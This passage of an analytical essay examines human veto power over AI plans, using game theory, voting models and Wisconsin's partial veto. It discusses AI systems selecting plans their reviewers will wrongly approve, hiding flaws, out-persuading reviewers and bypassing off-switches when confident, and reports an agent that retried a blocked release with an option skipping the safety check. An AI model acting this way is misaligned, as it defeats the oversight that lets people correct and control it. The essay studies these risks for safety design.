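But if the bad outcome is −1,000 instead of −20, the plan is worth −34.6 with the same reviewer. By rejecting a good plan, she loses at most its benefits, but she can lose everything by accepting a bad one.

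A reviewer who knew how often she was wrong would avoid this loss. About 7 per cent of the plans that look good to her are bad, which is far too many with −1,000 at stake, so she should refuse even a plan she likes. An offer can't leave her worse off than the fallback as long as she understands both options, but here she also has to understand how unreliable her own judgement is. Accepting would be worthwhile only if she let through fewer than 1.35 per cent of bad plans.

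More reviewers can help. Suppose several people each err 10 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the plan goes ahead only if all of them accept it:

| Reviewers who must all accept | Value if the bad outcome is −20 | Value if the bad outcome is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −34.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Three reviewers are best when the bad outcome is the catastrophic one, but with the milder one, a third reviewer does more harm than good by blocking good plans. This result depends heavily on the reviewers being independent, because three are no safer than one if the same misleading forecast fools them all.

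When disasters are rare, an unreliable veto can do more harm than good. If one plan in 1,000 leads to −1,000 and the rest are worth +10, a plan is worth 8.99 on average unreviewed and 8.89 with the reviewer who errs 10 per cent of the time. She loses slightly more value by blocking good plans than she saves by stopping disasters. If the disaster is −10,000, plans are not worth running unreviewed, but with her review they are worth about 8 on average. People who disagree about how bad the worst case is can therefore disagree about whether to keep a veto, even if they agree about how often the reviewer is wrong.

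### Plans chosen because they will pass

These calculations treat the plan as randomly chosen. A system that needs approval will choose plans partly for their chance of getting it, so the reviewer's error rate on random plans no longer measures her risk of approving a disastrous one.

Suppose a human reviewer would wrongly accept only one harmful plan in 1,000. She would almost always stop a harmful plan chosen at random. But if the system correctly predicts her answers to 10,000 independent harmful plans before showing her any, it will find about ten that she would accept. The chance that it finds none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. She is as careful as before, but the system can now show her only the plans she would wrongly accept. A reviewer who erred once in a million would be in the same position if the system searched ten million plans.

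*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, describes a similar advantage in conversation. An AI can write many replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician might have a team of speechwriters and use the speech most likely to work on the audience.

A system searching this widely will also find good plans that the reviewer would accept, but it might still prefer a harmful one because of its own goals. It could also choose a harmful plan even if it had no harmful goals. If Chidi judges water projects by the number of people they are forecast to supply, a system that ranks projects by his likely approval will favour those with inflated forecasts. Among projects of equal merit, it will rank the one with the most inflated forecast highest.

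Limiting the number of attempts helps only if the reviewer sees every plan the system considers. Yudkowsky would allow at least three tries, and Bostrom would end the project after a few vetoes. A reviewer who mistakenly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000 would accept one of three random harmful plans only 0.3 per cent of the time. But a system that can predict her answers may consider 10,000 harmful plans and discard the roughly 9,990 she would reject before showing her any, and none of those count as attempts.

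This conflicts with the veto's ability to give direction. Bela's veto keeps the malaria plan from taking the farmland because the system predicts her refusal and changes the plan. The same ability to predict her would let it find a plan that takes the farmland without her noticing. Yudkowsky's design avoids the conflict, at least in principle, because the machine does not try to please the Last Judge. The judge's test of the plan is then more reliable, but the judge has less influence over what the plan contains.

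### What a preview leaves out

A forecast of the whole future would be far too long for anyone to read, so something has to choose what goes into a summary. In her notes in *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace points out a problem with letting the system choose. Suppose a genie understands human values fairly well but has made a mistake, and its plan would make the future worthless. The flaw is probably subtle, because the genie would have avoided an obvious one. The user will notice it only if the genie draws attention to it, but the genie doesn't know the flaw matters.

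For example, a system might know that Bela wants farmers to keep their land, but not that she also cares who decides what to plant. When she asks about ownership under its malaria plan, it correctly reports that the farmers will all keep their deeds, but it may not mention that it will choose every crop itself. Bela then accepts the plan.

Grace argues that a preview helps in a middle range of cases, where the system knows that some feature might bother people but isn't sure whether it would. If the system is wrong about their values and doesn't know how, it is hard to see how its preview could reveal the mistake.

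Bostrom's separate oracle is a partial answer. One of its random biographies might describe a farmer who has to ask a machine what to sow. Such a biography helps if the flaw shows up in ordinary lives and the operator recognises it there. The oracle is less useful for choosing what to highlight if its builders gave it the same mistaken account of human values that the sovereign has.

### Voting on a plan without reading it

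Voters in referendums seldom read the full text of a measure, and Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, asks how well they can choose without reading it. As in the agenda-setter model, one proposer offers one alternative to a fallback that everyone knows, but here voters don't know where the alternative lies.

The proposer then does best by proposing exactly what it wants. A milder proposal would win no extra votes, since voters can't tell that it is milder. In the forest example, with a fallback of 30 and a system that wants 100, a reviewer who can read the plan gets an offer of 70. If she can't read it, the system might as well propose 100. She can still refuse, but her veto no longer wins her any concession. In Lupia's model, even slight uncertainty about the proposal has this effect. The further the fallback is from what the middle voter wants,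 the more likely the proposal is to pass, whatever it contains.

Voters can still learn from other people's behaviour, such as how much a proposer pays to get a measure on the ballot. In California in 1988, the average successful sponsor of a ballot initiative spent $755,000 to qualify it, and nobody spends that much on a trivial change. Suppose a proposer in the forest example has to pay so much that moving the outcome by less than 20 points isn't worthwhile. Since the fallback is 30, the plan must then be below 10 or above 50. A reviewer whose ideal is 35 can refuse it unread, because any such plan is further from her ideal than the fallback is. A reviewer whose ideal is 50 also learns something, but not enough to decide.

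This clue would be weak with a superintelligence, which could write another plan with almost no effort. Designers could make it give up something for each proposal, such as some of its computing time, but they would have to know how much it valued what it gave up.

The other clue is an endorsement from a fully informed and perfectly reliable person. If that person tells voters only that the plan involves more forest than the fallback, everyone who wants less forest than the fallback knows to vote no. Lupia also considers voters who learn the proposer's ideal plan. They make no mistakes, because they can work out that it will propose exactly that plan. So a reviewer who knew a system's goals for certain could judge its plan without reading it.

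Lupia tested part of the theory in laboratory elections:

| What voters knew | Votes that matched an informed vote | Elections with the outcome informed voters preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the proposal | 67% | 55% |
| That the proposer had paid to propose it | 73% | 86% |
| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

The jump from 55 to 86 per cent overstates how informative the clue was, because individual votes improved by only six percentage points. Lupia counts an election as having the right outcome whenever the proposer stays out, and a fee keeps some proposers out. Keeping them out would help in AI design too, but it works by making bad proposals unprofitable, not by improving the reviewer's judgement.

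Lupia also polled Californians who had just voted on rival insurance reforms in 1988. Voters who knew which groups supported each measure but couldn't answer questions about its details voted very much like similar voters who could answer them. This is encouraging for a reviewer with trustworthy advisers. But those groups understood the measures, and perhaps nobody except another AI would understand a superintelligence's plan well enough to endorse it.

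### How carefully people review AI agents

Software developers already have something close to a bare veto over AI systems, though only over small steps. In Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes and runs software on a user's computer. Originally, the agent by default needed the user's permission to run commands or change files.

Claude Code users accept nearly all of the program's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93 per cent, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97 per cent. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Many users have also given up part of the veto. According to the August figures, 62 per cent had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands,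 which are direct instructions to the computer.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence about accuracy. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

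The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is very low for a command chosen to be obviously dangerous. With a reviewer who let through 86.4 per cent of bad plans and refused 3 per cent of good ones, the first plan, with outcomes of +10 and −20, would be worth about −1.1, so people would do better to cancel it without reading it.

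Users are stricter with whole plans than with single commands, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Nobody has shown that they reject the right ones, and some users may just want a different approach. Still, the rejection rate is some evidence that people read more closely when they have one important thing to judge. A Last Judge with months to make one decision resembles the user reviewing a plan, while a reviewer who approves a running system's actions all day is more like the tester on her fifty-first prompt.

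Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March. The check passes riskier actions to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block them. In the August study, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. In an earlier test on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it blocked 83 per cent.

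After a refusal the agent can try another approach, but three refusals in a row stop it and bring in the human. If an agent kept attempting dangerous actions and the classifier had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each one, one would get through within three attempts 43 per cent of the time. Without the limit on refusals, one would eventually get through.

### Hidden flaws and persuasion

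The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

Researchers had reason to expect this kind of trouble. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for whatever its raters approve of. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lang and colleagues from the same year on raters who can't see everything that matters. Training on such ratings can lead a model to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. This is the same selection problem, except that the search for acceptable answers happens during training.

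The risk is greater if the system can argue with the reviewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations. A reviewer who knows that a system is arguing for her approval may be harder to persuade, but a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than the systems tested.

A reviewer is safer if the system that wrote the plan can't discuss it with her. A separate oracle can answer her questions, provided it doesn't prefer that she accept or reject the plan.

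### When the system prefers to be stopped

In the cases considered so far, a refusal always stops the plan. In the off-switch game, however, the robot can disable the switch and act without waiting for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when it would have an incentive to do so.

"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the robot's only aim is to maximise *U*, the value to the human, and that it is unsure what *U* is. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. She allows actions that are good for her and stops those that are bad, so being stopped also serves the robot's aim. If the robot thinks an action could be either good or bad for her, it strictly prefers to wait for her decision, which gives it useful information it cannot get any other way.

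When the human reviewer makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh her errors against its own uncertainty about the outcome. If a good outcome is worth +10, a bad one is worth −20, and she errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot does best to wait for her decision when it puts the chance of the good outcome between about 18 and 95 per cent. Below that range, it would switch itself off without asking. Above it, the robot would act without her permission, because it would expect to lose more from her mistaken refusals than from the bad outcomes she might catch. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, the robot has to be about 99.9 per cent confident of the good outcome before it bypasses her.

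Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

*π*′ is how quickly the human's chance of saying yes rises as the action gets better for her, so it measures how closely her answers track what is good. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

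Ignoring a refusal can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might consider every human reviewer as unreliable as the toddler. It would then bypass the reviewer when it was very confident, even though it could be wrong.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the system less certain about what people want. But a system that is too uncertain can't choose useful actions to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A system planning the long-term future would have an enormous number.

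Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's use of the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. A system that can predict a reviewer's answers learns nothing by waiting for them, but it also loses nothing if the reviewer is perfect and the delay does no harm. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, and the action is otherwise worth −20, a perfect reviewer adds only 0.02 to the expected value. Acting without review then looks better if the delay would lose more than that. Delay does harm in Bela's case, because people keep dying of malaria when she refuses.

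### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. A superintelligence would know much that its reviewer didn't, and Garber and colleagues show that this can give even a perfectly helpful system a reason to act without asking a perfectly rational human.

In their example, an assistant helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

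| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, even though she answers as before. Legacy code can do little harm and is worth running on average, so the assistant lets her veto only modern code, which might crash her computer.

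Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. A superintelligence that understands its reviewer well is closer to the second case.

Giving the human more information can make the assistant consult her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she can see the whole number, it does best to run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her short messages can also reduce its deference. If it can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it asks every time. That guarantee fails when it can tell her only part, and no system could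 tell her everything in a forecast of the entire future.

The same theory slightly supports using a reviewer who can say only yes or no. If she could tell the system everything she knows, it would have no need to consult her again, but because she can't, it may still need her answer. This doesn't always hold, because in another example restricting what the human can say makes the assistant wait less often.

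Garber and colleagues argue that a system that skips the veto only when doing so helps people can still be a concern, because the payoff in such a model may not capture everything people care about. Someone who wants to be asked before a machine acts on her computer loses something when the assistant runs legacy code without asking, and the payoffs in the table above don't include that loss.

### Which failures a refusal can stop

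*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as part of what the human communicates to the machine, along with preferences about its actions. A machine that people can turn off should shut down safely when they trigger a shutdown, should not prevent them from triggering it or force them to, and should otherwise do its job well. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. If a system ranked obeying a refusal this way above everything a plan could achieve, it would have no reason to go ahead after a refusal, even if it were completely confident in the plan.

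*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of systems without any special ranking. It argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will probably care whether it tries to avoid human orders. It accepts that an agent that cared little about those preferences would care little about disobeying.

Bostrom observes that a stop command works in benign failures but not in malignant ones. A system that has misunderstood what people want can still treat a refusal as evidence of its mistake, as the robot in the off-switch game does. But a system whose final goal is to carry out its plan learns from a refusal only that someone is blocking it. The off-switch game offers no reassurance about such a system, because the game assumes that the robot wants what the human wants.

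Agents can also get around a check without any such goal. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic describes the agents in this log as overeager, meaning that they went too far in trying to do what their users had asked.

A veto before launch doesn't depend on the system's obedience. In both Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's proposals, the sovereign stays off until the reviewer approves it, so it can't defend its goals, however malignant they are. The builders still have to trust whatever produces the forecast, and the reviewer will miss any flaw the forecast leaves out. Once she approves the system, only a further veto over it while it is running could stop the harm, and that veto works only if the system still obeys it.

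## From refusing to amending, and from sovereign to genie

A reviewer with a bare veto would have more control if the system's designers gave her further rights. They could let her choose from a menu of plans, strike out parts of a plan, amend it freely or issue commands of her own. In the forest example, where she wants 50 per cent and the fallback is 30, the value of each right depends on what the system wants:

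| Right added to the bare veto | System wants 100 | System wants 45 | System wants 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Choosing from a menu that the system writes | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Reducing the number in the plan | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Amending the plan | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Issuing commands | 50 | 50 | 50 |

These figures are for a system that knows her ideal, obeys the rules and may decline to present a plan. A system that wants 20 declines, because it prefers the fallback to any plan she would accept.

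### Choosing from a menu

A menu lets the reviewer choose the plan she likes best from several. But a system aiming for 100 can offer her only 70 and 95, so she takes 70, which she would have got without the menu. Requiring at least ten plans wouldn't help, since the system could add nine plans she likes less than 70. She can secure any plan on the menu once she has it, but until then the only outcome she can guarantee is the fallback.

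Designers could regulate what goes on the menu. If it had to include a plan at every tenth percentage point between the fallback and the system's favourite, she would choose 50. This is easy when plans differ in only one number. But a plan with ten features that can each be low, medium or high has 59,049 versions, and a plan for the world's future would have far more than ten features.

She would do better if rival systems competed to offer her plans. Suppose a second system wants no forest, and each system offers one plan. If the first offers 70, the second can win with 35, which is 15 points from her ideal instead of 20. The first then does better to offer 64, and the competition ends with both offering 50. This works only if the two systems don't make a deal against her interests, perhaps over some other feature of their plans.

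A system that is unsure of the reviewer's ideal may offer her a menu for its own benefit. Suppose it thinks her ideal is equally likely to be 40 or 80. If it offers only 100, a reviewer who wants 80 accepts and one who wants 40 refuses, so the average outcome is 65. If it offers both 50 and 100, the reviewer who wants 40 takes 50, and the average rises to 75. Only the system gains, because neither reviewer ends up closer to her ideal than she would with the single offer.

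*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* works out the best menu for a proposer when the reviewer's ideal could lie anywhere in a range. The proposer can always include its own favourite plan without loss, and it never needs to offer anything outside the interval between that plan and the fallback. It only has to decide how much of that interval to offer.

If ideals near the fallback are more common than ideals near the proposer's favourite, the proposer should offer every plan between the two. Any reviewer whose ideal lies in that range then gets exactly what she wants. If the proposer instead removed every plan between 50 and 70, reviewers with ideals between 50 and 60 would choose 50, and those with ideals between 60 and 70 would choose 70. When the lower group is larger, the proposer loses more than it gains. A proposer that dislikes risk enough should also offer the full range. But if ideals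 near its favourite are more common, and each point of distance from that favourite matters equally to it, the proposer should offer only its favourite plan, which leaves the reviewer with a bare veto again.

A reviewer therefore gets less choice when the system expects her to agree with it, because it sees less risk that she will refuse. By contrast, managers who delegate to use a subordinate's expertise tend to give more freedom to those who share their aims. If the system knows her ideal exactly, the model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's, with a single offer of 70. A superintelligence that predicts people well would be close to that case, so she should not count on it to offer her a useful menu.

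### Striking out parts of a plan

Bela would gain a lot from a right to strike out clauses. The system offered her a plan that ended malaria and took 60 per cent of the farmland. If those are separate clauses, she can strike the second and get what she wanted. With ten clauses that work independently, she could choose among 1,024 versions of a plan, so her answer could carry ten bits instead of one.

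A system that foresees this can make the parts of its plan depend on each other. For example, it might plan to fight malaria by taking over irrigated fields and draining them, so that if she strikes out the takeover, the plan no longer ends the disease.

On the forest line, a partial veto might let her lower the number but not raise it. Most American governors have a similar power over public spending and, as Bauer reported for the Associated Press, can only eliminate or reduce amounts. With that power, she could cut 100 to 50 even if the fallback were 0. This helps her against a system that wants too much, but not against one that wants 45, because she cannot add the missing five points.

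### Wisconsin's 400-year veto

Wisconsin's governor has a much broader power to delete. Legislators there had begun to put unrelated spending items into a single bill, so the governor had to accept or reject them all together, as Bela has to with malaria and farmland. In 1930, voters amended the constitution so that the governor could approve spending bills "in whole or in part".

In 2023 the Wisconsin legislature passed a budget that let school districts raise an extra $325 per pupil in "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Governor Tony Evers struck out words, digits and a dash until the phrase read "2023–2425", which extended the provision from two years to 402.

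In *Lemieux v. Evers*, Karofsky (2025) wrote for a 4–3 majority of the state Supreme Court that the veto was lawful. The challengers argued that 402 years cannot be a part of two years, but under the court's earlier decisions a governor's deletions stand if they leave a "complete, entire, and workable law" on a related subject, even if they change the policy considerably.

The state had already restricted this power twice, according to WUWM's *Wisconsin partial veto referendum passes* (2026). A 1990 change stopped governors from striking letters to make new words (the "Vanna White veto"), and a 2008 change stopped them from joining parts of separate sentences (the "Frankenstein" veto). The challengers argued that the 1990 rule should cover numbers too, but the majority answered that digits are not letters.

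The smaller the pieces someone can delete, the closer deletion comes to writing. If Evers could have struck the phrase about school years only as a whole, he would have had two options. Its nine words allow 512 combinations of deletions, and its 51 characters allow more than two quadrillion. Most of these are gibberish, but a longer text also allows many that make sense. Suppose Bela may strike any character and wants the plan to read "End malaria but take no farmland". She keeps the first E in the text, deletes everything up to the next N, keeps that, and so on. With ordinary English letter frequencies, she would need about 850 characters on average, or roughly 150 words on any subject. A plan for the world's future would be long enough to contain almost any short instruction she wanted to give.

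Even so, Evers could work only with the text he had. He had originally asked for increases of $350 and $650, followed by increases in line with inflation. By deleting parts of the text, he could make the legislature's $325 increase recur for four centuries, but he couldn't make it $650 or tie it to inflation, because the sentence had no 6 and no words about inflation.

Brian Hagedorn, one of the dissenting judges in *Lemieux v. Evers*, wrote that a veto is a power "of negation, not creation". He quoted a judge who had warned in 1978 that a governor must not "write with his eraser". Hagedorn preferred a stricter test that the court had suggested in 1935. Under that test, a governor may strike only parts that can be separated from the rest, and the veto fails if the legislature clearly would not have passed the remainder on its own.

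This older test usefully separates refusing from writing. Bela's deletion of the farmland clause would pass, because the system would rather end malaria without the farmland than do nothing. An instruction that she assembled letter by letter from a plan about forests would fail. Any result that passes is one the proposer would have chosen over the fallback, so Bela still needs the system's consent. The broader Wisconsin rule lets the person with the veto enact something the proposer would have rejected.

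Neither test checks whether the shortened plan works. A reviewer might strike out a clause about monitoring drug resistance because it seems intrusive. The remaining plan would still be complete and readable, but it might be worse than both the original and the fallback.

Legislators can also anticipate the partial veto when they draft bills, as Karofsky pointed out. For example, they can put a policy in a bill without spending, which the governor has to accept or reject whole. Later in 2025 the court struck down another of Evers's partial vetoes, and Newsday expected the ruling to lead the legislature to write spending bills in ways that get around such vetoes. In November 2026, 50.7 per cent of voters approved a change that bars governors from using the partial veto to create or increase any tax or fee, according to Isthmus' *2-1 count on constitutional referendums* (2026). Wisconsin's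 legislators needed several years to respond to one partial veto, whereas a system that predicts a reviewer's deletions can draft around them before she sees the plan.

### Amending the plan, and a reason to forbid it

A reviewer who can rewrite the number in a forest plan gets 50 from any system that ranks 50 above the fallback. But the right to amend can hurt her. With a bare veto, a system whose top choice is 35 offers 35, and she accepts. If she can amend, the same system can predict that she will change 35 to 50. It ranks 50 below the fallback of 30, so it presents nothing, and she ends up with 30. Designers could prevent this by requiring the system to present a plan, which she could then replace with her own.

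The more serious argument against amendment is that she may not know enough to amend well. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, ask why the US House of Representatives often forbids itself to amend its own committees' bills. The House can then only accept or reject a bill, which is a bare veto. It chooses this restriction itself, since it sets its own rules by majority vote.

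In their model, the result of a policy is the policy plus an unknown amount:

*x* = *p* + *w*

Here *p* is the policy that the House adopts, *x* is what happens, and *w* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The House wants *x* to be 0, while the committee wants it to be somewhat higher. The committee can spend resources to find out *w*. The House can see whether the committee has done so but not what it learned, although it may be able to infer that from the bill.

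If the House can amend, it will use anything it learns about *w* to move the result to its own ideal. The committee therefore has a reason to write bills that reveal little, and often has no reason to investigate *w* at all. If the House can't amend, the committee gets more of what it wants from knowing *w*, so it has more reason to investigate, and the House learns more from its bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the House often does better by giving up amendment, because better information makes up for a result that favours the committee.

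A simplified version of the forest example shows the trade-off. Suppose the plan sets a planting target, but the final forest cover may be up to 30 points above or below it, with every error in that range equally likely. The reviewer's ideal is 50 per cent cover and the system's is 60. If she sets the target without knowing the error, she aims for 50 and misses by 15 points on average. If the system can predict the error and sets the target to offset it, the cover is 60 per cent, which is 10 points from her ideal. She does better to let the system set the target, provided the fallback is bad enough for her to accept the system's plan.

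She can't rely on asking the system what the error will be and then setting the target to correct for it. Even if the target would be met exactly, the system could claim that 10 points' worth of seedlings will die. She would then raise the target to 60, and the system would get the forest it wanted. Once she realises this, she stops believing what it tells her.

If the system wants 100 per cent, letting it set the target would leave her as much as 50 points from her ideal, so she should instead set the target herself, even though she will probably miss. Gilligan and Krehbiel therefore limit their conclusion to cases where the two sides' preferences are not extremely far apart and information isn't too hard to acquire. The House must also be able to commit to the rule, because otherwise it would be tempted to amend a bill after learning from it what the committee knew.

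A superintelligence meets some of these conditions more easily than others. Commitment is the easiest, because designers can build the ban on amendment into the protocol. The effort of gathering information matters less than it does for a committee, since a system that plans the long-term future has to work out the consequences of its plans anyway. But that also removes half the argument for the ban, because nobody needs to reward the system for investigating, only for revealing what it finds.

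The condition about preferences causes the most trouble. Members of the House know roughly what a committee wants, but people want a veto over a superintelligence largely because they are unsure what it wants. They could do well by letting its plans through unchanged if they were confident that it shared most of their aims, but forbidding amendment gives up too much if its aims are far from theirs.

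The reviewer would also find it much harder to learn from the plan itself. In the model, the House is uncertain about one number, and it knows how that number and the policy combine to produce the outcome. A reviewer has no formula for predicting the plan's outcome, and she is uncertain about a vast number of things. A plan that fills the world with reservoirs might reflect what the system knows about future droughts, or just its preference for reservoirs.

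The argument is most convincing for a system that already has roughly the right goals but understands the world far better than its reviewer does. If Bela's system had taken over fields only because draining them was the one way to end malaria, her deletion would have let the disease continue. Gilligan and Krehbiel also mention changing who sits on the committee as another remedy. Under either rule, a committee whose preferences are closer to the House's is more likely to gather information the House can use. For AI, that means working on the system's goals as well as the reviewer's powers.

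### Commands

A reviewer who has the right to issue commands no longer has to wait for the system to propose a plan on the right subject. Chidi can ask for clean water even though the system has never offered it. If the system always obeys the reviewer's commands, the reviewer has what Wang calls Full Control of any fact that one available plan would make true and another would make false.

But a command covers only what Bela thinks to mention. Suppose she can tell the system to end malaria but can't veto how it does so. If it still prefers to manage all the farmland, it can obey her and also take the land. That leaves her 100 points from her ideal, compared with 60 when she had a veto and no commands. With both powers, she can refuse the first plan and then ask the system to end malaria without taking any farmland.

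So the right to command differs in kind from the right to refuse. A command lets her bring about the things she names, while a veto lets her reject a plan because of anything in it, including things she would never have thought to forbid.

### Is a vetoed sovereign still a sovereign?

A system that waits for commands and carries them out is a genie. When a sovereign gives its reviewer only a bare veto, it is less obvious which of the two she is dealing with. The argument that the system is still a sovereign has four premises:

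1. A genie gets its ends from its user, who supplies them through commands.
2. Under a bare veto, the ends come from the system.
3. The reviewer decides only whether the system may pursue those ends by carrying out its plan.
4. Deciding whether someone may pursue an end does not make you the source of that end.

It follows that adding a bare veto does not turn a sovereign into a genie. It only gives the sovereign a brake.

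Premise 2 can hold even though a sovereign's ends also come from people, through the mandate its designers give it. A genie's designers give it a standing goal too, which is to do what its user asks. The two differ when the user or reviewer changes. If Chidi takes over from Bela as a genie's user, the genie drops malaria and starts on clean water. If he takes over as a sovereign's reviewer, the sovereign keeps its goal and only works out which plans he would accept.

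Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. The reviewer in the forest example brought the plan down from 100 to 70, so her veto affected what the system did as well as whether it went ahead. Likewise, a planning officer influences a building when an architect who wants six storeys submits a design for four because the officer would refuse anything taller.

A defender of the argument can reply that the architect still wants six storeys and would build them if the rule changed. Likewise, the system still aims for 100 per cent forest and treats her refusal as an obstacle. This reply saves the conclusion, but it requires premise 3 to be about ends rather than plans, because her veto can change the plan a great deal without changing what the system is trying to achieve. Someone who cares mainly about results may reasonably reply that the source of the ends then matters less than the argument suggests,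 since a reviewer with a good fallback can get most of what she wants from a system with very different ends.

### Guessed commands, required permission and previews

The argument is harder to apply to a sovereign whose final goal is to do whatever people would have commanded. Nobody gives it orders, so by Bostrom's definitions it is a sovereign. Yet its aims come from people, much as a genie's do. If the relevant people wanted clean water instead of an end to malaria, it would supply clean water.

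Premise 1 therefore leaves out part of the distinction. A genie takes its ends from its user and also waits for the user to state them. The sovereign that guesses commands and a machine that carries out coherent extrapolated volition both take their ends from people but don't wait for people to state them. Adding a veto to either doesn't change where its ends come from, so the conclusion still holds. But a sovereign subject to a veto doesn't necessarily pursue ends foreign to its reviewer.

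Another objection is that a system that needs human permission for every step might not seem to have the open-ended mandate a sovereign is supposed to have. Like a genie, it spends much of its time waiting for a human.

A genie, however, has nothing to do until it receives a command, whereas a sovereign subject to a veto has already finished a plan and is waiting for an answer. After a refusal, the genie waits to hear what its user wants instead, while the sovereign may write another plan for the same goal. After completing a task, the genie stops, but the sovereign submits its next proposal. An AI with an office job can be a sovereign, and it would remain one even if a manager had to approve its purchases.

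The objection is right that a reviewer who must approve every plan has a large and continuing say in what happens, but this doesn't make the system any less goal-directed. Once a Last Judge has approved it, the system is an ordinary sovereign that no one can veto.

The user of Bostrom's genie-with-a-preview can confirm or refuse at the end, just as a reviewer with a bare veto can, but this doesn't make the genie a sovereign. Without the veto, the genie would still wait for commands and the sovereign would still pursue its mandate, which strongly supports the argument.

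The broader a genie's command, the less the genie differs from a sovereign. A user who tells a genie to end malaria has chosen a specific goal, but one who tells it to make the world as good as possible has left nearly every choice to the genie, which may then work on that one command forever. If she can only confirm or refuse its plans from then on, she is in almost the same position as a sovereign's reviewer.

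Adding rights to the bare veto can turn the system from a sovereign into a genie. A right to choose from a menu or to reduce numbers leaves the choice of ends with the system. Whether a right to amend does so depends on its limits. In Wisconsin, a governor's deletions may not leave a law that is unrelated to the original bill. Under such a rule, Chidi could rewrite everything in a malaria plan but couldn't turn it into a plan for clean water. Without that rule, and if the system had to present a plan, he could cross out malaria and write in any goal he liked. The system would then be a genie, even if people still called his changes amendments.

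### Approval as a target

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Under a bare veto, by contrast, the system chooses the plan that best serves its own ends from among those the reviewer would accept.

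In the forest example, if the reviewer rates plans by how close they come to 50, an approval-directed agent chooses 50, whereas a vetoed system with a fallback of 30 chooses 70. If her ideal moves to 55, the approval-directed agent chooses 55 and the vetoed system chooses 80. The approval-directed agent chooses her ideal whatever the fallback is.

It does this without receiving a command, so premise 1 needs another correction. People can supply a system's ends by judging its actions as well as by giving it orders. An Arbital essay by Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. All three work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, so they are much closer to genies than to sovereigns, which may pursue very long-range objectives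 of their own.

Filan (2025) interviews David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that uses a related idea. The method trains a system to take actions that a human considers generally good, and it optimises each action without looking ahead to later rewards. The human is supposed to provide the foresight instead. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system learns to set up an exploit over several steps to score well.

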